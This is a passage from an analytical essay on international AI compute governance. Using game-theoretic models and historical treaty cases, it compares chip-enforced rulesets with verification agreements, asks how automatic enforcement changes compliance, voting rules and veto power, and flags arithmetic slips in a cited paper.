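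A verification-based agreement can also collapse more suddenly than one that chips enforce. Every member would own large numbers of unrestricted chips, and after one serious breach they could all start using them for forbidden work at once. A ruleset built into the chips would slow this down, at least among members that had not found a way around it.

### Working through the model

Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival powers makes the comparison more precise. In the model, cheating is worse than keeping the agreement if $W(1-p)q < 1$, where $W$ is the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement, $p$ is the risk of catastrophe, and $q$ is the first cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. (These are U(W), P(doom) and P(W|D) in the paper.) With $W = 1.5$ and $p = 0.1$, this holds if $q$ is below $1/(1.5 \times 0.9)$, or about 0.74.

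The choice between the two kinds of agreement mainly affects $q$. If the other side can detect cheating quickly and respond at once, $q$ stays near 0.5, and the agreement holds comfortably. But if one side escapes a ruleset while its rival is still bound by it, $q$ might rise above 0.74.

With a high enough risk of catastrophe, cheating does not pay even for a state that is sure to beat its rival. To find that level, set $q = 1$, the most tempting case. The condition becomes $W(1-p) < 1$, which rearranges to

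$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{W}.$$

The paper prints this threshold as $1/W$, twice. That does not follow from its own inequality and appears to be a slip.

| Value of winning, $W$ | Risk above which cheating never pays, $1 - 1/W$ | Threshold as printed, $1/W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |

The two formulas agree only when $W$ is 2. The printed version overstates the risk of catastrophe needed to make cooperation safe for smaller prizes and understates it for larger ones. With $W = 3$ and a 40% risk of catastrophe, the printed formula implies that cooperation is safe, but a cheater with a 90% chance of winning would expect $3 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 1.62$, well above the 1 it gets from the agreement. The error doesn't affect the 74% figure.

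### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody knows the value of $W$, which is how much winning is worth relative to the agreement, and it matters a great deal. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise, but $W$ might be anywhere from 2 to 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they had. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and $q$ at 0.5, the agreement fails once $W$ exceeds about 2.2, so even immediate detection would not be enough for most of the range from 2 to 10.

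The 10% risk of catastrophe is also a guess. Aarne and Petrie base it partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher figure because they expect an uncontrolled race to be more dangerous than average. But a government's decision depends on its own beliefs about the risk, which may be quite different from the researchers'.

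Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to count defeat as no better than catastrophe, since most states would prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. If losing is worth $L$ instead of 0, the condition becomes

$$(1-p)\left[qW + (1-q)L\right] < 1.$$

With $L = 0.5$ and the other values unchanged, the first cheater's chance of winning has to stay below 61% rather than 74%.

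The model gives both powers the same odds of winning, which is hard to reconcile with the figures on chip production. Suppose the United States had a 90% chance of winning if it cheated first. With $W$ still at 1.5, it would keep the agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 26%. A state with a large lead could also slow down and take more care, as Aarne and Petrie point out. When $W$ is 1.5, a 40% risk should deter even a state that is certain to win. But if that state could use its lead to cut the risk to 20%, cheating would be worth 1.2, which is more than keeping the agreement.

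Even when the inequality holds, a state may cheat because it expects its rival to do so. For example, $W = 1.5$, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.7$ just satisfy the inequality. Cheating against an honest rival then yields about 0.95, slightly less than honesty. Against a cheating rival, honesty yields 0.41 and cheating yields 0.68, assuming each side has an even chance if both cheat at once. A state therefore does better by cheating if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will cheat. If faster detection brought $q$ down to 0.6, that threshold would rise to 58%. Faster detection reduces both the reward for cheating and the damage from misplaced trust.

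This supports Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification, but their model leaves out one advantage of a ruleset, which is that most attempts to get around it might fail. Suppose one attempt in five succeeds, and success brings a 90% chance of winning the race. With $W = 1.5$ and $p = 0.1$, a successful attempt is worth about 1.22. If failure carried no penalty, trying would be worthwhile however low the odds were. If the penalty were more than about 5% of the agreement's value to the state, trying would no longer be worthwhile. Imposing that penalty would require inspectors to discover the attempt and governments to be willing to punish it.

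## What do states gain from being able not to comply?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state breaks an agreement because it hopes to win a race. Governments also fail to carry out decisions for more ordinary reasons. After losing the 3-to-2 vote, D's government promised a bill for next year. It may be stalling on its company's behalf, but it may also have nobody in the ministry who understands AI training, or face an election in six weeks. Treaty bodies tolerate many such failures, and some researchers think the bodies last longer as a result.

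### Unclear rules and governments that cannot keep up

The best-known case for patience is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), by two lawyers who had served in the US government. They argued that states seldom decide to violate a treaty, but they treated this general tendency to comply as a working assumption because it is hard to measure. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to see how to turn that record into a rate of compliance. The closest they came to a count was a manuscript by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in two hundred years of US foreign relations in which the country might seriously have broken an inconvenient commitment.

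In their account, much apparent cheating comes from unclear treaty wording. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that still counted as the edge. In other cases a government cannot do what it promised. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures. Large economic changes also take time, so a state on its way to complying can look like a violator.

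If this diagnosis is right, punishment is usually the wrong remedy. Chayes and Chayes would offer money and technical help, settle disputes about what the treaty means, and press the offender to explain itself until it runs out of excuses. They also think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as most American communities seem content when highway drivers average about ten miles an hour over the limit.

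Chips would make some of this patience unnecessary. D's ministry would need no AI experts for the lower limit to take effect on governed chips, although it would still need people to run the registry and admit inspectors. Disputes about what a rule means would come before the vote instead of after it. E's government counted one training run as two, but engineers writing a ruleset have to decide beforehand whether the counter resets between phases. Members would also have to agree on any lead time in advance and write it into the ruleset as a starting date.

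Negotiators often choose vague wording because they cannot agree on anything more precise. A processor cannot enforce a vague rule, so the members would have to settle their disagreement first or leave the point out of the ruleset.

### What a good record of compliance can hide

This explanation does not fit every missed target. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution was clearly worded and gave its parties enough time, and states with more political capacity complied no better than others.

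Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raise a broader objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept the finding of Chayes and Chayes and their allies, whom they call the managerial school, that states mostly comply. But they compare the group's reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and they have little reason to spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

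Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their trade model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a while. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the deal. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37%.

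The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues give fits their argument fairly well. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbon emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where trade rules became stricter, the penalties for breaking them became stronger too. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they required deep cuts but had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seem.

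Both schools cite a rule on oil tankers as a success, and it is the closest parallel to a rule built into a chip. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil tankers could discharge with their ballast water, but nobody could easily check, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and water apart. Chayes and Chayes report that compliance came close to 100%. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. This threat gave owners a reason to install the tanks, which then left captains no choice about complying at sea.

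A limit on training runs is shallow for a country with no large data centres but very deep for D, whose company was about to exceed it. Persuasion is least likely to work on states like D, whose compliance matters most.

### Time at home and the strength of an objection

Downs and colleagues suspect that leaders deliberately write weaker penalties into treaties than they could. Every leader knows that some industry will one day demand protection when refusing would be politically ruinous, but can't predict when. Leaders therefore settle on penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that any of them can cheat when the pressure becomes extreme.

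A moderate penalty also reveals how much a state cares, which a simple vote does not. Suppose that retaliation would cost either D or E 2 units of whatever its government values. Ignoring the new limit is worth 3 to D and 1 to E. D then breaks the rule and E keeps it, and the other members learn that D's stake is greater than 2. If chips enforce the limit, both states comply, both complain bitterly, and nobody can tell which complaint is serious. (The signal depends on a credible threat. If A, B and C were known to be too timid to retaliate, E would break the rule as well.)

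Chips would also rule out what researchers call selective exit, in which a state remains a member but does not apply a decision it dislikes. A formal escape clause might restore some of that freedom. Without one, if D's government wanted more time, it would have to ask for a later starting date before the vote. After the vote, it would have only until the old ruleset expired.

Bargaining before a vote can protect a government in trouble, as the European Union's dispute over apple wine shows. In 2007 the European Commission proposed a legal definition of wine that covered only drinks made from grapes. Makers of Ebbelwoi, a cider-like drink from the German state of Hesse, would have had to rename it. Hesse's parties were campaigning for an election and competing to denounce Brussels. Other governments could have outvoted Germany, but the Council of the EU, in which national ministers pass laws,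 instead sent the matter to an informal committee. The committee gave Germany what it wanted and asked for nothing in return.

Kleine and Schramm (2025), in *Taming of the shrews?*, study a similar habit in the European Council, where the heads of government meet. Members show goodwill to a colleague in difficulty and expect the same when they are in difficulty themselves. A leader who abuses this goodwill breaks no formal rule, so the others cannot impose official sanctions. Kleine and Schramm find that they instead protect the habit by forming a united front against that leader.

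A group that votes on chip rules could do all of this, since the favour comes before the decision. But it might have less reason to. European governments are considerate partly because a government they overrule may delay the law or refuse to apply it, which would weaken the rules for everyone. If D's chips will enforce the decision whatever D does, A, B and C can outvote D without that risk.

### Losing without a public defeat

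Governments that lose a vote often prefer to hide it. The Council of the EU can pass many laws by a qualified majority, yet about 80% of these decisions appear in the public records as unanimous. Novak (2014), in *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*, attributes this partly to fear of blame. Ministers who can see that the others have enough votes drop their objections instead of recording them. *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* drew on voting figures and interviews with Council members, and found that few laws had passed despite negative votes or abstentions at any time since the late 1980s.

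The voting figures alone cannot separate hidden defeats from real compromises, because both look unanimous. The claim that states hide their defeats therefore rests largely on what insiders say. *The Opacity of Consensus* (Novak, 2011) does describe a plausible motive, which is that few countries gain anything by advertising that they lost.

D could do the same with a signed ruleset. Once A, B and C have signed, D's signature makes no difference to the chips, but it lets D's government tell voters that it helped to shape the new limit. If D refuses to sign, the missing signature may reveal its refusal. Some cryptographic schemes prevent this by producing one combined signature that does not show which members signed, but they would also make it harder to hold a government responsible for a bad rule.

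So governments could no longer limit the effects of a defeat, though they could still hide the defeat itself. A minister who quietly gives way in Brussels can often rely on officials at home to enforce the law leniently. With chips that enforce the vote automatically, D's minister would instead have to explain why the company's chips had stopped working.

### Breaches that other states keep quiet about

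States sometimes do little even when another state's breach is obvious. The ABM Treaty plainly forbade the large radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

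Chayes and Chayes think patience worked here, because one radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence system. But they also mention that some observers thought American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the Soviet Union to build this one even further inland.

A state that wants a rule to survive may hide another state's breach, as Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. When a breach becomes public, other states learn that breaking the rule is more common than they thought, and so less shameful. A neighbour may also discover that it is in danger and break the rule to defend itself. In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer keeps quiet if it cannot reverse the breach and expects exposure to provoke more breaches. Otherwise it does better to publicize the breach.

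They tested this on thirteen secret nuclear weapons programmes, using declassified American documents. US officials concealed what they knew about five of them, in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and pre-1990 Iraq. In each case they believed that pressure would fail and that other countries might respond by seeking nuclear weapons. By 1969 they had concluded that Israel already had a weapon. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and the two governments agreed to keep the arsenal secret. South Korea depended heavily on American trade, loans and protection. US officials leaked its plans to the press and threatened to cut its aid, and it suspended the programme in 1976.

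Thirteen cases is a small sample, and Carnegie and Carson had to judge for themselves how worried officials were in each. Israel, India and Pakistan had also never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they broke a wider norm rather than a promise they had made. The documents are more persuasive than the tally because they record officials giving these reasons in private.

Concealment also has a drawback. Once states suspect that the enforcer hides some breaches, they are no longer reassured when it reports no breach, and one of them may arm itself against a programme that does not exist.

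Chips would prevent some breaches, and in those cases there would be nothing to conceal. But if A's intelligence service found a secret data centre in D, A would face much the same choice as Washington did in 1969. A ruleset might even make A more tempted to keep the discovery secret, because B's and C's chips would go on applying the limit, and their governments would have no reason to change it while they didn't know about the data centre.

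A verification-based agreement would make this kind of silence harder, because every state that expected a proof from D would notice that it was missing. Members that wanted some discretion could send the proofs to a small technical body that would decide what to disclose.

### The penalty that the General Assembly avoided

Members of an organisation may also overlook a breach because punishing it would do more damage than the breach. The United Nations faced this problem in 1964. Under Article 19 of its Charter, a member that owes at least two full years' contributions "shall have no vote in the General Assembly". The Assembly may make an exception only if the failure to pay is beyond the member's control.

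The Soviet Union could pay but refused to. The UN General Assembly had charged all members for peacekeeping forces in Egypt from 1956 and in the Congo from 1960, but the Soviet government held that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could authorise such forces and their costs. France refused to pay for the force in the Congo. In July 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the organisation, and the Assembly accepted this opinion in December. By late 1964 the Soviet Union and several of its allies had passed the two-year limit on arrears, and France was due to pass it on 1 January 1965.

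The American government argued that the loss of the vote was automatic, so the Assembly had nothing to decide. The Soviet government replied that only a two-thirds majority could take a member's vote away, and warned that it would have to reconsider its attitude to the UN. Neither side was keen to settle the dispute. When the delayed session opened on 1 December, the members had agreed to take up only business they could settle without objection, and therefore without voting. They chose a president and approved spending by acclamation. To fill seats on the Security Council, delegates privately told the president their preferences, and the president then announced the result.

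Albania tried to break the arrangement in February 1965 by demanding a return to normal voting. The United States let a single procedural vote go ahead, on the understanding that it did not affect the dispute over Article 19, and Albania lost by 97 votes to 2. In August the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that the United States would stop insisting on the penalty, but reserved the right to make similar exceptions for itself. The Assembly resumed voting that autumn, and the Soviet Union kept its vote without having paid the disputed bills.

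Article 19 gave the members no choice about the penalty, but they still controlled whether anybody voted. With chips, the guarantee processor would do the counting. If a ruleset locked the chips of any state that fell too far behind on its payments, they would lock on the due date even if diplomats objected. The members could still spare the state, but somebody would have to draft an exemption and enough approvers would have to sign it, whereas in 1964 the members only had to do nothing. If every approver had a veto, one state as determined as Albania could block the exemption.

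### Who gets the leniency

Many smaller countries, including Iran, Venezuela and Sudan in January 2022, have lost their votes under Article 19 because of unpaid contributions, and the Assembly did not suspend voting to spare them.

Randall Stone's book *Controlling Institutions* (2011) describes a similar pattern at the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble if they agree to change their policies. Stone combines a game-theoretic model with statistics on loan sizes, loan conditions and how strictly the Fund enforced those conditions. In ordinary cases the Fund follows its formal procedures. When the United States cares strongly about a borrower, it can take control through informal practices, and the borrower tends to get easier treatment. Weaker members accept this because the Fund would be worth much less to them without American support. In return, they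 have more say over routine decisions than their power alone would give them.

Leniency also makes promises worth less to everyone who relies on them. Suppose that a limit on dangerous training runs fails if even one state breaks it, and that each of the other four states has a 95% chance of keeping its word. A can then be about 81% confident that all four will comply. If a habit of excusing breaches lowers the figure to 80% for each state, A's confidence falls to about 41%. (This treats the four decisions as independent, although one breach might well encourage others.)

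Chayes and Chayes expect states to tolerate less noncompliance when more depends on what the others do, and they note that the United States acted firmly in the 1970s to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building plants that could produce plutonium for weapons. A, B and C can overlook a run that goes slightly over the limit if they only want to keep their companies level with D's, but not if they believe that one such run might cause a catastrophe.

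However, chip enforcement would not end favouritism. A state with signing power could still win an exemption by threatening not to sign. A state without that power could not make this threat, and it could no longer get around a decision by delaying, reading the rules in its own favour or relying on its neighbours' indifference.

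## How does automatic enforcement change the value of a vote and the best voting rule?

If D cannot delay or reinterpret the lower limit after losing the vote, the vote matters more, and so does the number of votes a decision needs. The 3-of-5 rule exposes D and E to bad decisions, but unanimity would let either of them block a limit that the group badly needed. Most theories of voting weigh these two risks and assume that the losers obey, but governments that lose a vote often don't.

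*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) drops that assumption. It works out the best voting rule when nobody can force an outvoted government to comply, and compares it with the best rule when somebody can. The difference between the two shows roughly how chip enforcement would change the best rule.

### The best rule with and without enforcement

In the model, $N$ countries face a series of yes-or-no decisions about joint action, such as lowering the limit on training runs. The action works only if every member takes part, and it then gives each member a benefit $B$. The cost of taking part is $\theta_L$ for some members and $\theta_H$ for others, where $\theta_L < B < \theta_H$. Low-cost members gain $B-\theta_L$ from the action and support it, while high-cost members lose $\theta_H-B$ and oppose it. Each government knows only its own cost, so the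 group needs a vote to find out how many members are in favour.

Suppose first that an outside authority can make everyone comply. The members choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on in future decisions, so they all want the rule with the highest average payoff. With $k$ supporters, the action is worthwhile if the supporters gain at least as much in total as the opponents lose:

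$$k(B-\theta_L) \geq (N-k)(\theta_H-B).$$

Solving for $k$ gives the best quota, which is the number of yes votes that a decision should need:

$$q^* = \left\lceil \frac{N(\theta_H-B)}{\theta_H-\theta_L} \right\rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The quota is half the votes if an opponent loses as much as a supporter gains, and four-fifths if an opponent loses four times as much. Members have no reason to vote dishonestly, because a false vote can only replace the result they want with one they don't.

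Without the authority, an outvoted government can refuse to take part. The action then fails, and the government avoids a loss of $\theta_H-B$. In return it risks future cooperation, since Maggi and Morelli assume that a single refusal ends joint action for good. How much this matters depends on the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight a government gives to the next decision compared with the current one. If $U(q)$ is the average payoff per member from each decision under quota $q$, all future decisions together are worth $U(q)$ times $\delta/(1-\delta)$. The best quota therefore survives only if

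$$\theta_H-B \leq \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,U(q^*).$$

If this condition fails, unanimity is the best remaining rule. In the model, a unanimous decision needs no enforcement because every member gains by taking part.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't make outvoted states more willing to carry out a decision. A state that loses by 4 to 1 avoids as large a loss by refusing as one that loses by 3 to 2. A higher quota also blocks some worthwhile decisions, which makes future cooperation less valuable and refusal more tempting. Only a unanimity rule removes the temptation, because no state can then be outvoted.

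### An example with five states

In an example with five members, $B=1$, $\theta_L=0.4$ and $\theta_H=1.8$, each member independently favours any given action with probability 0.7. A supporter gains 0.6 and an opponent loses 0.8. The formula gives $5 \times 0.8/1.4 = 2.86$, so the best quota is three.

A 3-to-2 vote produces a total gain of only $3 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. A 4-to-1 vote produces 1.6 and a unanimous one produces 3. These results have probabilities of about 31%, 36% and 17%, so the average payoff per member under the 3-of-5 rule is

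$$U(3)=\frac{0.309 \times 0.2+0.360 \times 1.6+0.168 \times 3}{5} \approx 0.228.$$

Under unanimity only the last term counts, which leaves about 0.101.

| Votes needed | Average payoff per member | Discount factor needed without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.228 | 0.778 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.216 | 0.787 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.101 | None |

Majority rule is worth more than twice as much as unanimity, but without enforcement it works only if the discount factor is at least about 0.78. Moving to four votes raises that minimum slightly.

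The discount factor reflects patience, but it also falls if a government might lose power before the next decision or if decisions are far apart. If the five states vote every three months, they can sustain majority rule as long as they value something a year away at 37% or more of its value today. That threshold rises to 94% if they vote every four years. A body that frequently updates its chip rules might therefore sustain majority rule even if the chips enforced nothing.

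This assumes that the members would punish a refusal. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge that a group would be tempted to forgive the offender instead of giving up cooperation forever, and suggest that it could expel the offender, which would harm the other members less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a punishment would have to deny the offender the benefits of at least five decisions to deter refusal. Given how often states overlook one another's breaches, D might reasonably doubt that the others would impose such a punishment.

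Chip enforcement removes the condition, so the five states could use the 3-of-5 rule however little they cared about the future. For states that would otherwise need unanimity, switching to that rule is worth about 0.128 per member per decision. If installing and inspecting the chips costs more than that, they would do better to keep unanimity. States that already meet the condition gain nothing from enforcement in the model.

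The closest theoretical counterpart to a voted ruleset is probably an arrangement in *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev 2013). In their model, supporters and opponents of an action can each spend resources to get their way. Members can avoid this conflict by handing resources to a neutral agent, which carries out the action only if enough of them vote for it. Their example is the International Monetary Fund, whose staff and board manage a bailout after the members approve it. With such an agent, cooperation no longer depends on how much governments value the future. Each member has to pay for the agent, but Schneider and Slantchev find that members might be willing to spend a large part of their resources on one when no other arrangement works. Governed chips would play a similar role if states had installed them before the vote and trusted them to be neutral.

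### Sensitive and technical decisions

Many organisations use different rules for different subjects. The European Union generally decides by majority but requires unanimity for foreign policy and for admitting new members. Maggi and Morelli explain this difference by governments' temptation to defy votes they lose. The temptation is stronger on sensitive issues, because a government has more to gain by defying the result but risks the same future cooperation as on any other issue.

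Suppose half of the five states' decisions are sensitive, with the costs used above, and half are technical, with costs of 0.6 for supporters and 1.3 for opponents. The best quota for both kinds is three votes. Without enforcement, the group can use majority rule for everything only if the discount factor is at least about 0.79. Between 0.67 and 0.79, it should decide technical matters by majority and sensitive ones by unanimity. Below 0.67, it needs unanimity for both.

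If chips enforce the results, this reason for treating sensitive issues differently no longer applies. The best quota depends on the ratio of an opponent's loss to a supporter's gain, so doubling both doesn't change the quota. A vote on the training limit might matter far more than a vote on a software repair and still not need a larger majority. Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of a supermajority for replacing the whole system would need a different justification, such as the risk that the losers would suffer much more than the winners gained.

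Maggi and Morelli also find that majority rule is easier to sustain among members with similar interests. The total value of future cooperation deters members from refusing to comply, and that value is higher when they agree more often. This holds even though members who usually agree would lose little by requiring unanimity. In the example, the required discount factor falls from 0.78 towards 0.66 as members' interests become more alike. With enforcement, similarity does not affect the best quota.

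These predictions match some broad patterns. NATO and the World Trade Organization rely on unanimity, while the European Union and the International Standards Organization have moved from unanimity towards majority voting. The model predicts that an organisation may make this switch as it gains members, but never switch back. Maggi and Morelli don't test this statistically, and a few well-known cases could have other explanations, such as governments coming to trust one another more.

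### What the losers could charge for complying

When nobody can force D and E to comply, A, B and C may have to pay them to do so. With a discount factor of 0.75, future cooperation is worth about 0.69 to each member, less than the 0.8 that a loser avoids by refusing. Maggi and Morelli show that payments can close this kind of gap. Here the winners would need to give each loser about 0.12 after the action, which after a 3-to-2 vote means about 0.08 from each winner.

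With payments, the winners might not pay, and a supporter might vote no to collect. In this example, the payment is small enough that the winners keep their promise to pay and governments vote honestly. But if governments cared very little about the future, no such scheme would work, because the winners would break their promises too.

With chip enforcement, A, B and C would get the limit without paying anything, so D and E would lose the vote and get no compensation unless the members had already written it into the treaty.

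### If the limit works without everyone

The assumption that one state's refusal defeats the action doesn't fit a limit meant to slow AI development in general, because restraint by four of five states would still help.

Maggi and Morelli extend their model to actions that become more valuable as more states join, and find a similar result. If governments value the future enough, the group can use the rule that would be best with enforcement. Otherwise, only the states that voted yes take part. But the model assumes that states that stay out get no benefit, which is unrealistic for AI limits. D would be safer if its rivals slowed down, even if its own company carried on.

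Suppose that the limit works just as well without D. D then gets the full benefit of 1 without bearing any of the burden if it cheats, but loses 0.8 if it complies. Its temptation to cheat grows from 0.8 to 1.8, and majority rule needs a discount factor of about 0.89. Supporters are tempted too, because each can save 0.4 by letting the others bear the burden, so even unanimity now needs a discount factor of about 0.80. Chips would then be useful even if every state had a veto, because they would hold states to limits that those states had voted for.

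### How much more a vote is worth

Automatic enforcement makes winning a vote more valuable and losing it more harmful, because the losers cannot evade the result.

Suppose that after a 3-to-2 vote in an ordinary treaty body there is a 60% chance that D and E both comply and a 40% chance that both refuse. A, B and C each give up 0.4 to take part in either case, but receive the benefit of 1 only if D and E comply. Each therefore expects to gain 0.2, while D and E each expect to lose 0.48. If chips enforce the limit, each winner gains 0.6, which is three times as much, and each loser loses 0.8, which is two-thirds more.

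A single vote changes the result only if exactly two of the other four members are in favour, which has a probability of about 26%. Multiplying this by the average stake gives the value of a vote. With chips it is

$$0.26 \times (0.7 \times 0.6+0.3 \times 0.8) \approx 0.17,$$

compared with about 0.075 in the treaty body. In this example, then, enforcement more than doubles the value of each vote.

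Automatic enforcement also affects how large the majority should be. In the treaty body, a 3-to-2 decision leaves the members worse off in total because the supporters often bear the burden of a limit that fails, so the members would do better to require four votes. When chips enforce the decision, a 3-to-2 vote leaves the members better off in total, so in this case enforcement favours the smaller majority.

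But enforcement could also raise the best quota. Under a treaty, a state facing a ruinous decision can break the rule, so it never suffers the full loss. If chips forced opponents to bear a loss of 2.4 instead of 0.8, the best quota would rise to four, and any larger loss would make unanimity the best rule. A guaranteed minimum of permitted computing would limit the damage and make a smaller majority easier to justify. Aarne and Petrie think such a minimum would make states more willing to give up a veto, although major states would probably still refuse to risk indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

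### What governments pay for influence over votes

The United Nations Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and military action, provides some evidence of what an influential vote is worth. Five of its 15 members are permanent and have a veto, while the other ten serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. By one common measure, each permanent member has 19.6% of the voting power and each temporary member has less than 0.2%. By that measure, there would be little reason to pay a temporary member for its vote.

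*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that developing countries received while on the council with what the same countries received at other times. On average, a country's American aid rose by 59% while it was on the council, or about $16 million a year, and its UN development aid rose by 8%, or about $1 million a year.

Security Council members might receive more aid for reasons other than vote buying. A seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country's rising international standing might win it both a seat and more aid. To separate these explanations, Kuziemko and Werker sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Countries choose when to run for a seat, but they can hardly predict which crises will occur during their term. Members received almost no extra American aid in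 the quietest years, but their aid rose by nearly 170%, or about $45 million, in the busiest years. Aid also began to rise in the year of a country's election and fell back soon after its term ended. A lasting change in the country's needs or reputation would not easily explain that timing.

Kuziemko and Werker could not show that the aid changed any votes. Nobody knows how a country would have voted without it, and governments tend to propose a resolution only when they know it will pass. Threats may matter too, not just rewards. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

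Later work supports the general finding. *Foreign aid funnel?* reanalysed a 2014 study of aid to council members by shuffling the dates of their terms to create false membership histories. If the real dates had mattered no more than the false ones, the original result could have been a statistical accident, but the reanalysis largely confirmed it. *UN Security Council membership* (2023) lists studies that found similar increases in aid from Japan and Germany. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* adds records of how members voted between 1960 and 2015. It argues that the United States rewards its allies openly with aid, but uses IMF loans for countries that American voters distrust.

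These sums are a poor guide to the price of a vote on chips. Forty-five million dollars may matter a lot to a poor country but would hardly sway China or the United States. The commercial stakes could also be much larger. If a data centre's chips cost $4 billion and last four years, a limit that leaves them idle for one month wastes about $83 million of the purchase price. A government might pay a smaller member a large sum to prevent that.

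A vote that chips enforce would also be safer to buy. In a treaty body, a state can take the money, vote yes and then fail to carry out the decision. With a signed ruleset, the buyer can pay once the voter delivers its signature, and the chips then enforce the rules. Organisations that vote by cryptographic key already face the risk of vote buying, and *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes how software could automatically pay members of blockchain organisations to vote as a buyer directs.

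The voting rule affects how many votes the buyer has to pay for. Under unanimity, the buyer can block a new limit by buying one state's vote. Under the 3-of-5 rule, blocking the limit takes three opponents, so if D and E already opposed it, the buyer would have to win over one more state.

### How many votes it takes to block a rule

The arithmetic of blocking a new rule is the same as that of blocking an extension. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a group needs at least

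$$n-k+1$$

votes. Aarne and Petrie's text gives $n-k$, which is one too few. With a 3-of-5 rule, their figure would let D and E block the limit with two votes, although A, B and C have the three they need. With a unanimity rule, a state with no votes at all could block everything.

Aarne and Petrie think every major state would insist on a veto. They fear that without one, a majority could use the ruleset against a single state, for example to force the leading AI developer to share its technology. *Governable AI* (2025) compares a voting rule with such vetoes to a parliamentary majority. Members of parliament don't usually have a personal veto, but this mistake doesn't affect the view that major states would insist on one. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that even some multinational companies could have enough leverage to negotiate votes for themselves.

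If several states want a veto, the threshold has to rise. Suppose there are 100 votes and an update needs 67. Blocking it then takes 34 votes, so at most two states can each have a veto. If the threshold is 75, blocking takes 26 votes, and three states can each have a veto, with 22 votes left for everyone else. Five vetoes require a threshold of at least 81, and at 81 those five states hold all the votes. A higher threshold would leave some votes for other countries, but they could never pass an update that one of the five opposed.

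Maggi and Morelli's main model cannot produce such an arrangement, because all its members are alike and either everyone has a veto or nobody does. In their closing remarks, they suggest that powerful states might get vetoes if they would lose less than others if the organisation collapsed, since the threat of ending cooperation would not deter them. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) models unequal members and finds that the best self-enforcing system gives them different voting weights. Under some conditions, only a small council votes on each decision and some of its seats rotate, much as on the Security Council.

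In these models, a strong state gets extra voting power so that it will comply with decisions it dislikes. Automatic enforcement by chips would make the extra power unnecessary, at least for states that could not escape the mechanism. But the fear that Aarne and Petrie describe would remain and would probably grow, because a state that lost a vote could no longer protect itself by ignoring the result. Automatic enforcement would therefore make majority rule workable while giving powerful states a stronger reason to reject it, as the great powers did when they gave themselves vetoes on the Security Council.

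Aarne and Petrie think major states might accept a system without vetoes if they were unsure enough about who would be outvoted. Maggi and Morelli similarly assume that no state knows which side it will be on. That assumption may be realistic for a long series of unrelated decisions, but it is less so for limits on training runs. The United States already knows that it has far more computing power than China, and both know that a strict limit would restrict them more than a country with no large data centres. A state that expected to oppose most new limits would not judge the voting rule by the average payoff of 0.228.

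## Do states bargain harder when they cannot evade the result?

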